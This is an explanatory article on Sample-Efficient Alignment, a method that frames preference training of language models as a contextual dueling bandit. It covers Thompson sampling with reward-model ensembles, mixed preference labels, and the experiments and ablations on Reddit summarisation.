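# Sample-Efficient Alignment (SEA): online alignment of language models as a contextual dueling bandit

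## What does it mean to treat alignment as a contextual dueling bandit?

Sample-Efficient Alignment (SEA) is a method for training a language model on people's preferences with as few comparisons as possible. "Alignment" here means only adjusting a model so that its responses match what people prefer. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that SEA needs two to five times fewer comparisons than ordinary online training. They developed the method by treating alignment as a contextual dueling bandit, a learning problem that earlier researchers had studied with search engines in mind.

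SEA addresses the cost of preference training. This training relies on preference queries, in which a judge sees a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Each answer carries very little information, so developers collect a great many. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, cite OpenAI's work on aligning GPT-3, which took 40 labellers and more than 100,000 labelled examples. They add that the problem is most acute in areas such as health and science, where expert judgement is expensive. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, still gave their conventional baseline 200,000 simulated choices.

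### How comparisons train a model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written demonstrations. They then use human comparisons of responses to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score well.

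Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Here r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. If y scores 1 and y′ scores 0, the judge prefers y with probability 0.731. The training loss for that comparison is −ln 0.731, or 0.31, if the judge picks y, and −ln 0.269, or 1.31, if the judge picks y′. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total loss, so that they predict the judges' choices as well as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

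The reinforcement learning stage then maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant times the KL divergence from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards strange responses that the reward model scores too highly because no judge compared anything like them.

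Direct optimisers skip the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they pursue the same objective with the same data, without a reinforcement learning algorithm. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), calculates a reward from the policy itself. This reward is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Suppose training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, relative to the reference model. The two logarithms then differ by ln 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the implied reward gap is 0.139, and the implied probability that a judge prefers the first response is 0.535. DPO adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the judges' answers. Two alternatives, IPO and SLiC, apply different loss functions to the same ratios.

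### Prompts as contexts, responses as actions

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's payoff. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions and finds out only which one won. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added a context, meaning information that arrives before the choice and affects which action is best. In the paper's web search example, the context is the information the search engine has about the user and the query, the actions are candidate rankings of documents, and the engine shows a blend of two rankings to determine which one the user favours.

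For a language model, the context is the prompt and the actions are the possible responses. The annotator is the preference oracle, an unknown function P that gives the chance of one response beating another for that prompt. The learner can query P but cannot inspect it. A policy is any rule for choosing an action given a context, so a language model is already a policy. Mehta and colleagues formalised the selection of preference data in this way a year before SEA, and *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) also described its problem as an instance of the contextual dueling bandit.

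Regret measures how much worse the chosen responses are than the best available one. Write a* for the best response to a prompt, and a and a′ for the two that the learner shows. The immediate regret of that query is

R = P(a* beats a) + P(a* beats a′) − 1.

If both responses are as good as the best, the best response beats each with probability one half and the regret is zero. Suppose instead that the best response has a reward of 2 and the learner shows responses with rewards of 1 and 0. Under Bradley–Terry, the best response beats them with probabilities σ(1) = 0.731 and σ(2) = 0.881, so the regret is 0.731 + 0.881 − 1 = 0.612. After adopting Bradley–Terry, Liu and colleagues define regret more simply as the best reward minus the average reward of the two responses shown, which here is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

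Reward regret and preference regret reach zero together, but they are not proportional. Suppose both responses in one pair fall 1.5 short of the best response in reward, while another pair contains the best response and one that falls 3 short. Reward regret is 1.5 for both pairs, but preference regret is 0.635 for the first and 0.453 for the second. Preference regret also cannot exceed 1, because a response can do no worse than lose every duel, while reward regret can grow without limit.

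Both formulas assume that a best response exists. Dudík and colleagues doubted this and proposed a more general target, the von Neumann winner, which is a randomised policy that has at least an even chance against every other policy. In rock-paper-scissors, no single move beats the others, but a player who picks each move with probability one third has even odds against any opponent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. If one response beats all the others, the only von Neumann winner is the policy that always gives that response.

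Under Bradley–Terry, ties aside, every prompt has such a response, which is the one with the highest reward. The target is then the policy with the highest expected reward, provided the policy can choose the best response to each prompt separately. But a real model has to trade prompts off against each other. Suppose model A's reward is 5 higher than model B's on a third of prompts and 2 lower on the rest. Model A has the higher average reward, but judges would prefer its response only 41% of the time.

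### Live users and paid annotators

How much a poor response matters depends on who is judging. When a chatbot service asks a user which of two drafts is better, as ChatGPT sometimes does, the user is looking for help, so the learner has to keep total regret low while it learns. This is the explore-and-exploit setting. When a developer pays annotators to compare responses, nobody relies on those responses, and only the quality of the final policy matters. Bandit researchers call this best-arm identification.

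In the worked example, showing the responses with rewards 1 and 0 adds 1.5 to a live service's regret. A developer with paid annotators pays only the fee, which may be well spent if the answer settles something the learner was unsure about. Dudík and colleagues had already distinguished learning that counts regret in every round from learning that explores first and exploits afterwards. SEA has a selection rule for each setting but focuses on paid annotators, which it treats as the main case for most practitioners.

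Some earlier work does not fit clearly into either category. Liu and colleagues classify the method of Mehta and colleagues as explore and exploit, but the method's stated goal is a final policy whose shortfall is small even on its worst prompt, which is much closer to best-arm identification.

### Online interaction and active exploration

Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for a sample-efficient method from the bandit view. The first is online interaction, in which the learner acts, gets feedback, updates its policy and draws its next responses from the updated policy. The second is active exploration, which means choosing which responses to compare based on what the learner can learn from the feedback. They sort earlier methods by these two properties, and the table shows their classification as of late 2024.

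| Family of methods | Online interaction | Active exploration | What writes the candidate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF and offline DPO | No | No | The starting policy or another model |
| Iterative training | In a few large rounds | No | The policy from the previous round |
| Online DPO | Yes | No | The current policy |
| Uncertainty-based selection with a fixed policy | Yes, for the reward model only | Yes | A fixed policy |
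| APL, XPO and SELM | Yes, though early tests ran few rounds | Yes | The current policy |

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, point out that developers usually train offline, on a fixed dataset of comparisons collected in advance, because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect. As the policy changes during training, the comparisons come to describe responses that it no longer produces. On a summarisation task, the win rate of offline DPO fell sharply after about 3,500 training steps.

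Iterative training is a compromise in which developers collect a batch, train on it, and collect the next batch with the improved policy. Asghari and colleagues tested an iterative version that gathered 25,600 choices between retrainings and an online version that updated after every 64.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, online DPO, samples two responses from the current policy, has a large language model pick the better one, and immediately updates the policy. On the summarisation task, human raters preferred online DPO's output in 64% of cases and offline DPO's in 8%, and the rest were ties. Exploration is still passive because the two responses are drawn at random, so a query is largely wasted when the learner could already predict which response would win. Guo and colleagues also call a method "online" if a reward model trained on older data scores the policy's new responses. Liu and colleagues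 reserve the word for fresh queries to the oracle, so they class iterative DPO as only partly online.

Dwaracherla and colleagues did the opposite, exploring actively with a fixed policy. For each prompt, a small model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 candidate responses, and the learner used its uncertainty about their rewards to pick two for comparison. Only the reward model learned from the comparisons. To produce a response, the system sampled many candidates from the same fixed model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This is a clean test of exploration, but the system can only give responses that the fixed model would write.

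Three methods from 2024 had both properties and also trained the policy. In APL, from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), the current policy writes a pair of responses for each prompt in a large batch, and the learner sends only the top-ranked pairs to the judge. According to the summary in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the ranking uses the entropy of the policy's output and the certainty of the preference that DPO implies. XPO, from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), adds an optimism term to the DPO loss that favours responses the policy has not tried enough. SELM closely resembles XPO. All three depend on DPO, and Liu and colleagues note that the methods' original experiments covered only a few rounds of interaction. SEA is meant to have both properties and work with any direct optimiser. It decides what to compare using Thompson sampling,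 which picks the response that looks best under one randomly drawn, still plausible reward function.

Sample-Efficient Alignment classifies the work of Christiano and colleagues as passive, which is hard to defend. Their 2017 system trained an ensemble of reward models, used each model to predict the outcomes of many possible comparisons, and sent people the comparisons on which the predictions varied most. This is active exploration by any ordinary definition, and the policy was training at the same time. The selection rule had mixed results and made performance worse on some tasks.

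### Where the framing fits badly

Liu and colleagues write that their formulation subsumes recent approaches such as online RLHF and online DPO. That description is less general than it sounds, but it is accurate for a model that answers one prompt at a time and learns from pairwise judgements.

A bandit problem has a single step, so the learner's action doesn't affect the next context. In contrast, Christiano and colleagues trained robots and Atari players whose actions changed what they saw next, and their reward model added up rewards over every step of a short clip. The single-step framing loses nothing for a task such as summarising a post, because the whole summary can count as one action. In a long conversation, however, an early response alters the user's next message, and a learner that treats each turn as independent of the previous ones ignores this effect.

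The regret also omits the KL penalty. A policy with zero regret gives the best response every time, whereas the RLHF objective rewards a policy for keeping some probability on everything the reference model might write. A policy can therefore be optimal for RLHF and still have positive regret in the bandit problem. The analysis behind XPO avoids this mismatch by including the penalty in the problem.

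The most serious restriction comes from Bradley–Terry, which cannot represent circular preferences, although dueling bandits can. As Dudík and colleagues observed, a population can have circular preferences even if every member is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use a classic example with three equal groups. One group ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. There is no best response, so a* in the regret formula is undefined. A Bradley–Terry model trained on each pair equally often would give all three the same reward and predict even odds where the true split is two to one. The von Neumann winner still exists and gives each response a third of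 the time.

It is less clear how often this happens. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that a reward model can match the majority's choices only if they contain no cycle. They also prove that if at least three people rank responses at random under a standard statistical model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, and a response that beats all the others becomes unlikely. This second proof assumes a limit on how much more attractive one response can be than another. That seems reasonable for poems or opinions, but much less so for a question with a correct answer, where most judges will agree. A cycle among mediocre responses is also harmless if some other response beats them all.

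Research on dueling bandits has long been divided over whether to assume transitive preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) distinguishes papers that make this assumption and look for the best action from papers that allow any preferences and need another definition of "best". SEA and XPO both assume transitivity, and XPO leaves general preferences to future work. SEA's main experiments cannot show how well it works when the assumption fails, because their preference labels come from a reward model that gives each response a single score, which rules out cyclic preferences.

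## How does SEA choose what to compare, and how does it learn from the answer?

SEA chooses comparisons by Thompson sampling, a rule for bandit problems that dates from 1933. The learner keeps a probability distribution, the posterior, over the reward functions that could explain the answers it has received. In each round it draws one reward function at random from the posterior and takes the action that scores highest under it.

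Under this rule, the learner picks each action about as often as it is likely to be the best. If, given the evidence so far, response A has a 70% chance of being best and B has a 30% chance, the learner picks A 70% of the time. Early in training the plausible reward functions differ widely, so the learner tries many responses. As answers accumulate, the functions converge and the learner settles on the response that scores highest under them.

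A learner with only one estimate of the reward can get stuck on a wrong answer. Dwaracherla and colleagues followed one prompt through training, with a simulated judge that preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 queries, a learner that favoured high estimated rewards but did not track its uncertainty still predicted that the judge would favour the less preferred response. The learner that used Thompson sampling also made this mistake at times, but its range of plausible predictions always included the right answer, and it eventually recovered. This example covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often tracking uncertainty matters.

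### The ideal algorithm

Liu and colleagues begin with an algorithm that can't be run on a language model, and then approximate it. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, so the learner can calculate every preference from reward functions and only needs a posterior over those. When a prompt x arrives, the learner draws a reward function r from the posterior and selects the response y with the highest r(x, y). It then selects a second response to compare with y, sends the pair to the oracle, and adds the answer to its data.

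How the learner chooses the second response depends on who is judging. When live users judge, it draws another reward function and picks the response that scores highest under it, redrawing until that response differs from y. This is double Thompson sampling, which Dwaracherla and colleagues had already used with language models. Both responses have some chance of being the best, so the user should see two reasonable drafts.

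For paid annotators, the learner selects the response b that maximises

Var[σ(r(x, y) − r(x, b))],

where the variance is over the posterior. Each plausible reward function gives a probability that the judge will prefer y to b, and the learner looks for the b on which those probabilities differ most. If three reward functions all give a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero. The judge's answer is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it would not help to decide which reward function is right. If they give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.107 and the answer will count against at least one of them. This is how the rule isolates epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce.

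The sigmoid also means that the rule gives little weight to some disagreements between reward functions. If one reward function puts y ahead of b by 4 and another by 8, they give y win probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, so the judge's answer would do little to distinguish them.

With paid annotators, SEA uses Thompson sampling to choose only one response in each pair. Liu and colleagues avoid using it for both because double Thompson sampling can keep testing responses already known to be good while better alternatives go unexplored. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, Stanford's course materials, similarly distinguishes measuring preferences accurately from making good decisions immediately, and associates Thompson sampling with the second goal.

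An algorithm could choose both responses for their variance. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested such a rule, called infomax, and pointed out that it may use queries to refine the score of a response that earlier answers have already shown to be poor. SEA's rule is a compromise in which every comparison includes a response that might be the best.

This algorithm is unusable as written for three reasons. Computing the posterior over reward functions is infeasible for a large neural network. Searching every possible response is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10^235 sequences of 50 tokens. Finally, the algorithm produces a distribution over reward functions, but the developer wants a model that writes responses.

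### An ensemble in place of the posterior

SEA replaces the posterior with an epistemic reward model, an ensemble of 20 small neural networks called heads that share one pretrained transformer with 0.4 billion parameters. The transformer converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and each head converts those numbers into a score using two hidden layers of 128 units. Training changes only the heads. Because they share the transformer, scoring a response with all 20 takes little more computation than scoring it with one. SEA picks a head at random instead of drawing a reward function from the posterior.

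The heads start with different random weights and then learn from the same answers. Training minimises the sum, over all heads k, of

L(φₖ) + λ‖φₖ − φₖ⁰‖.

Here φₖ stands for the head's current weights and φₖ⁰ for its initial weights. L is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the comparisons collected so far. The other term penalises distance from the initial weights. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 after a coarse search.

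This penalty helps preserve the disagreement between heads. Where the comparisons give clear evidence, L outweighs the penalty and the heads converge on similar predictions. The heads stay near their different random starting points where there is little evidence. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe the untrained heads as samples from a prior, the range of reward functions that the learner considers plausible before it sees any data.

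The minus sign that Liu and colleagues print in front of λ is almost certainly a misprint. They describe the term as regularisation towards the initial weights and cite Dwaracherla and colleagues, whose formula adds the penalty. The *ActiveUltraFeedback* website describes a reward model of the same design and also says that regularisation keeps each head close to its initialisation. With a minus sign, training would push each head away from its initial weights. It could even lower the loss without limit by adding an ever larger constant to all of a head's scores, since the constant cancels out of every comparison.

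The ensemble only roughly approximates a posterior. Its 20 heads can represent only 20 reward functions at a time, and they all depend on the same frozen transformer. If the transformer converts two different responses into nearly the same numbers, every head will give them nearly the same score. The heads will then agree that the two responses are about equally good, even if the learner has no evidence about them.

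### Twenty candidates in place of every response

SEA deals with the enormous number of possible responses by having the current policy write 20 and searching only among those. Liu and colleagues call this policy-guided search. They derive it from a distribution proportional to

π(y | x) · exp(U(y)/η),

where π is the policy and U is whatever the learner wants to maximise, either a head's score or the variance above. This distribution favours responses that the policy is likely to write and that also have a high U. As η shrinks towards zero, U dominates, and in practice SEA simply takes the candidate with the highest U. It uses the same 20 candidates to select both responses in a pair.

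SEA draws fewer candidates than the 100 that Dwaracherla and colleagues used, but its policy improves during training, so the candidates should too. The search can still miss excellent responses that the policy rarely writes. If such a response has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw, 20 draws will include it 18% of the time, and 100 draws 63% of the time.

SEA therefore uses more computation to reduce the number of queries to the judge. For each comparison, it generates 20 responses and discards 18, while passive online training generates only two. The extra computation is worthwhile when judges are expensive, but not when the judge is a cheap model.

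### One round with three heads

To see how the two selection rules differ, suppose the ensemble has three heads and the policy has generated three responses, A, B and C.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Chance that A beats B | Chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.269 | 0.289 |
| Head 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.622 | 0.550 |
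| Variance across heads | | | | 0.039 | 0.082 |

SEA picks a head at random. If it picks head 1, A has the highest score and enters the comparison.

With live users, SEA now picks heads until one ranks a response other than A first. Heads 1 and 3 both rank A first, so the opponent is always B, head 2's top-ranked response. C can never appear because no head ranks it first. As printed, this rule would repeat forever if every head ranked the same response first. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping after 30 attempts and choosing an opponent at random.

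With paid annotators, SEA selects C as the opponent, because the variance for C is about twice the variance for B. C has the lowest average score, at 0.57, against 1.67 for A and 1.5 for B. But head 1 scores C very low, while the other two heads score it only slightly below the response each scores highest. SEA would also have chosen C as the opponent if it had picked head 2 at the start and selected B, since the variance for B against C is 0.052.

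Either answer is informative. If the judge prefers A, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.02 for head 1, 1.24 for head 2 and 0.60 for head 3, so training changes head 2 the most. If the judge prefers C, the losses are 4.02, 0.34 and 0.80, so training changes head 1 sharply. A service with live users would have good reason to avoid this comparison, because C has the lowest average estimate across the ensemble of any available response.

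### Training the policy on mixed labels

The remaining obstacle is that a developer wants a language model, and an ensemble of reward models cannot write anything. SEA trains the policy on the same comparisons, using a direct optimiser. With DPO, the loss for one comparison is

−ln σ( β ln [ π(y⁺ | x) π_ref(y⁻ | x) / ( π_ref(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x) ) ] ),

where y⁺ is the response that won, y⁻ is the one that lost, and π_ref is the reference model, which in SEA is always the fine-tuned model that training started from. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, the fraction is 1, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Training lowers the loss by making the winning response more probable and the losing one less probable, relative to the reference model. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1.

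SEA can use other direct optimisers because it selects pairs with the ensemble rather than the policy's implied rewards. IPO takes the logarithm of the same fraction and penalises its squared distance from a fixed target, 1/(2β), so it also penalises the policy for making the gap between the responses too large. SLiC's loss for a pair falls to zero once β times the logarithm reaches 1, while DPO's loss stays above zero however wide the gap.

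The policy also has to generate useful candidates for the next round, and Liu and colleagues argue that training it only on the oracle's answers makes those candidates less useful. Thompson sampling needs the response that ranks highest under whichever head SEA picks. A policy trained only on the oracle's answers moves towards responses that are good overall, and it may stop generating the ones that a particular head would rank highest. The heads' rankings of the 20 candidates would then differ less.

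SEA's remedy is mixed preference learning, in which randomly chosen heads provide some of the labels. The oracle labels all of the first 1,000 samples. After that, it provides about 70% of the labels and the heads provide the other 30%. The policy therefore trains on about 100 comparisons for every 70 the oracle labels.

In the example above, heads 1 and 3 score A above C, and head 2 scores C above A. If a randomly chosen head labels this pair by picking the higher score, A wins two times in three. DPO training on such labels alone would bring the policy's implied probability that A beats C to two thirds, so the policy would still write responses like C some of the time. If all three heads had scored A higher, every label would have favored A, and training would have kept pushing the policy towards A. The labels therefore push the policy strongly towards one response where the heads agree,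 and let it keep producing both kinds where they disagree. If all the heads share a mistake, the labels can also push the policy strongly towards the worse response.

SEA trains the heads only on the oracle's answers, so later queries can still correct them. If the heads also trained on labels they predicted themselves, the ensemble could become more confident without learning anything about the oracle.

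Liu and colleagues compare this arrangement to Dyna, a reinforcement learning design that Richard Sutton published in 1990. A Dyna agent learns a model of its environment from experience, then trains on both real experience and experience generated with the model. Such a model usually has to predict how the environment will change after each action. SEA's problem has only one step, so its model only has to predict which response the judge will prefer, which the ensemble already does. Ordinary online DPO learns without such a model, because it keeps no separate prediction of the judge's preferences.

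Models that learn continuously can forget what they learned earlier when their data change, and SEA's data change whenever its policy does. Liu and colleagues leave this problem to future work, although the heads keep retraining on comparisons from earlier rounds. A later method, POETS (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026), trains an ensemble of policies instead of a separate reward model, and each policy implies its own reward function.

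### The full loop

SEA starts with a policy identical to the fine-tuned model, 20 heads with random weights, and no comparisons. Each round then runs as follows.

1. A prompt arrives, and the current policy writes 20 candidate responses.
2. SEA picks a head at random and selects the candidate that this head scores highest.
3. SEA selects an opponent. For live users, it picks heads at random until one of them has a different favourite. For paid annotators, it takes the candidate for which the heads' predictions vary most.
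4. The oracle labels the pair, and SEA stores the answer. After the first 1,000 samples, the ensemble provides the label in about 30% of rounds, and SEA does not store it.
5. The heads train on five batches drawn at random from all the stored answers.
6. The policy trains on the newly labelled pair, using DPO, IPO or SLiC.

The published algorithm handles one prompt per round for simplicity. In the experiments, SEA processed prompts in batches of 128, and the updated policy generated the candidates for the next batch.

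## What did the experiments find, and which parts of SEA produced the gain?

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on one task, summarising Reddit posts from TL;DR, a dataset that researchers often use to study learning from preferences. The policies were Pythia models, an open family of language models, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. All three had already been through supervised fine-tuning on the summarising task. The experiments used 50,000 prompts and allowed at most 50,000 preference queries.

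Preference feedback came from a reward model instead of people. The model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked highly on the RewardBench leaderboard. It scored two summaries at a time, and the one with the higher score counted as preferred. It has 20 times as many parameters as the transformer that SEA's ensemble is built on. Liu and colleagues followed Dwaracherla and colleagues in choosing a much larger model for feedback, because human preferences may be more complex than anything the learner can model.

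Skywork also graded the results. The win rate is the share of posts on which Skywork scores the trained model's summary higher than a reference summary. Comparisons within one model size use the summary that the policy wrote before preference training as the reference, and comparisons across sizes use the dataset's summary.

Using one model for both jobs is reasonable for measuring how quickly a learner picks up a judge's preferences, but it does not show that people would like the summaries. If Skywork overrates some style of writing, a policy that adopts the style wins more often, and a method that searches 20 candidates for high scores may find that style sooner than one that samples at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later found that win rates can rise while a model's general abilities decline.

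Skywork's answers also contain no noise. If one summary's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, Skywork picks the higher-reward summary every time, so one query is enough to identify the better one. A judge who followed the Bradley–Terry model would pick it only 52.5% of the time, and a majority vote would need about 1,100 answers to be right with 95% probability.

Dwaracherla and colleagues used a much noisier simulated judge, which drew each answer at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities. On average, it had only a 62% chance of judging the same pair the same way twice. Their best active method still matched passive exploration's performance at 30,000 queries with only about a tenth as many, although they never trained the policy. Active exploration can therefore work with a noisy judge, but SEA's reduction in queries with Skywork is a poor guide to the reduction it would achieve with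 human annotators.

### The baselines and the software

The baselines were offline and passive online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC, plus APL and XPO, which work only with DPO. Liu and colleagues left out SELM because it is so similar to XPO. They ran every experiment three times with different random seeds and reported means and standard errors.

The APL and XPO runs used the settings that their original papers recommend. The APL paper, *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, used at most 512 labels on TL;DR and retrained the model from its starting point after every 128. SEA's experiments allowed about 100 times as many labels and updated the policy continuously, so APL might have done better with settings tuned for these conditions.

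Fully online training is slow because the policy must generate responses, the oracle must label them, and the policy must update before the next batch can begin. With batches of 128, a budget of 50,000 comparisons takes about 390 rounds. Liu and colleagues argue that many earlier studies ran only a few rounds because no fast open-source system existed, even though the theory behind those studies' methods usually assumes many rounds.

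They therefore built their own system, oat. It divides the work among actors that generate responses, a learner that updates the policy, and an oracle that runs as a separate service. The learner sends its weights to the actors after every update. According to its project page, *OAT* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), oat includes SEA, APL and XPO, so other researchers can rerun the comparison. In January 2025 the developers added reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning.

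On eight A100 GPUs, oat processed a batch of 128 samples up to 2.5 times faster than TRL, Hugging Face's training library. The speedup was largest with the 2.8B model. This test ran ordinary online DPO, so it doesn't measure how much time SEA's extra sampling adds. Much of the speedup came from vLLM, a library for faster text generation. TRL's online trainers now support vLLM too, according to Hugging Face's *Speeding Up Training*, so the comparison applies to TRL as it was in late 2024.

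### SEA against offline and passive online training

Online training beat offline training at every model size and with every optimiser, and SEA beat both. Liu and colleagues present nearly all of their win rates as curves without numbers. The exception is offline training with the 1B model, for which they report a win rate of around 70% with all three optimisers.

The claim that SEA needs two to five times fewer queries than passive online training to reach the same win rate applies to DPO. The multiple depends on the win rate chosen. If passive online DPO needed 50,000 queries to reach a given win rate, SEA would need between 10,000 and 25,000.

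A multiple of this kind can make a small lead look large. Once the passive curve has nearly levelled off, gaining one more percentage point of win rate may take thousands of queries. A method that is one point ahead will then appear to save thousands of queries, even though a reader might barely notice the difference between the summaries.

With the 1B model, SEA improved much more with DPO than with two other optimisers, IPO and SLiC. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain IPO's smaller gain, because Liu and colleagues tried four values of its main setting and reported the best results, while they used only one value for DPO. The two-to-five-fold saving was achieved with DPO, so developers who use another optimiser will probably save less.

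The earlier active methods lost their advantage as the models grew. APL learned much faster than passive online DPO at 1B but performed almost the same at 6.9B. XPO finished slightly ahead of passive training at 1B and behind it at the two larger sizes. APL's result at 1B is consistent with its original test, in which an 805-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 512 labels beat human-written summaries 60% of the time, compared with 56% when the pairs were chosen randomly. Oh and colleagues later found almost no benefit from APL with newer models.

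Liu and colleagues do not explain why APL's advantage faded. It may be because APL uses the policy's own implied rewards to choose comparisons, so the quality of its choices changes with the policy. SEA uses the same separate ensemble at every model size. It kept its lead up to 6.9B parameters, which is the best evidence that its method of choosing pairs is more robust, but 6.9B is still small for a language model.

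None of these results account for computation. SEA generates 20 candidates per round and gets oracle labels in about 70% of rounds, so it generates about 29 responses per query, compared with two for passive training. Even if SEA needs two to five times fewer queries, it generates roughly three to seven times as many responses to reach the same win rate.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the price of a label. If SEA halves the number of queries, it saves money when one label costs more than generating about 25 responses. If it cuts queries by a factor of five, the threshold falls to about five responses. These figures leave out the cost of training and of scoring candidates. A human judgement on a pair of short summaries should easily cost more than either threshold, but a label from a small reward model may not. The experiments took about two years of A100 GPU time in total.

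### Which components produced the gain

SEA differs from passive online DPO mainly in using an ensemble to choose which responses to compare and to label some of the pairs the policy trains on. A system with a reward model can also answer a prompt by best-of-N selection, generating several responses and returning the one with the highest score. Liu and colleagues separated these factors by testing seven variants, all with the 1B model. Every variant trained its policy with DPO except one, which kept the policy fixed.

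| Variant | How it picks pairs | What the policy trains on | What it returns at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive online DPO | At random | Oracle labels | One response from the policy |
| Active choice only | With the ensemble | Oracle labels | One response from the policy |
| Full SEA | With the ensemble | Oracle and ensemble labels | One response from the policy |
| Passive online DPO with best-of-N | At random | Oracle labels | The highest-scoring of several responses |
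| Active choice with best-of-N | With the ensemble | Oracle labels | The highest-scoring of several responses |
| Full SEA with best-of-N | With the ensemble | Oracle and ensemble labels | The highest-scoring of several responses |
| Fixed policy with best-of-N | With the ensemble | Nothing | The highest-scoring of several responses from the starting policy |

Among the variants that return a single response, active choice beat passive online DPO, and full SEA beat active choice alone. The order was the same with best-of-N selection. In that comparison, the passive variant also had an ensemble of reward models, which it trained on randomly chosen pairs and used to select its answers. Active choice still did better, so its benefit doesn't come only from having a reward model at test time.

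Active choice therefore helps on its own. The improvement from ensemble labels is harder to interpret because either of two effects could explain it. The labels are meant to keep the policy's candidates useful for exploration, but they also give the policy extra training. For the same number of queries, full SEA trains its policy on up to 43% more pairs than active choice alone.

None of the seven variants picks pairs at random while still training on ensemble labels. Such a variant would have helped to separate these effects. If it performed nearly as well as full SEA, developers could get most of the benefit without generating 20 candidates per prompt.

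The ensemble's frozen transformer comes from LLM-Blender, a 2023 project that ranks language model outputs by comparing them in pairs. The transformer may therefore have learned features useful for judging responses before SEA collected any preference labels. This may also have given SEA an advantage over passive online DPO, which has no such component. Running SEA with an ordinary pretrained transformer of the same size would show how much this matters.

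### Why a fixed policy stops improving

The fixed-policy variant, which follows the method of Dwaracherla and colleagues, improved while the ensemble was learning the oracle's preferences, then levelled off. Once the ensemble can reliably identify the best of the available responses, more labels can't help, because the policy keeps generating the same kinds of response.

Best-of-N selection has diminishing returns as N grows. Suppose the rewards of a policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. With a perfect reward model, the best of 20 responses will average 1.87 standard deviations above the policy's mean, and the best of 100 will average 2.51, so five times as much generation adds only 0.64 standard deviations. Training the policy raises the mean, and best-of-N selection can then start from that higher level.

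Dwaracherla and colleagues also saw their curves level off, but they attributed this to the reward model's limited capacity. Although both that and a fixed policy can limit performance, the fixed policy is the more likely cause in SEA's ablation, because the variants that trained their policies used the same kind of ensemble and did not level off in this way.

### Three ways to choose a pair

In another experiment with the 1B model, Liu and colleagues compared three rules for choosing pairs: SEA's rule for live users, its rule for paid annotators, and pure uncertainty, which picks the pair with the highest ensemble uncertainty regardless of quality.

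The experiments measured performance in two ways. For a live service, they averaged the win rates of the responses each method proposed for comparison during training. For paid annotation, they regularly tested the latest policy on held-out posts.

The live-user rule had the highest win rate during training, and pure uncertainty had the lowest. For a given number of queries, the paid-annotator rule produced the best policy, followed by pure uncertainty and then the live-user rule. The difference between these rankings supports the distinction between the live-user and paid-annotator settings.

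Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the live-user rule's weak final policy. The rule keeps comparing responses that are both probably good, so it learns less from each answer. Two responses of similar quality also produce smaller gradients, so each comparison changes the policy less.

The second reason is incomplete. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* splits DPO's gradient into two parts, one of which is a weight that grows as the policy's implied rewards disagree more with the judge. The weight is 0.5 if the policy gives both responses the same implied reward, and 0.269 if it already puts the response the judge prefers ahead by 1. Similar quality therefore does not make this weight small.

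The other part is the difference between the changes that would make the winner more likely and those that would make the loser more likely. When two summaries share most of their wording, these changes largely cancel. The explanation works if the live-user rule tends to choose summaries with similar wording. That is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not measure it.

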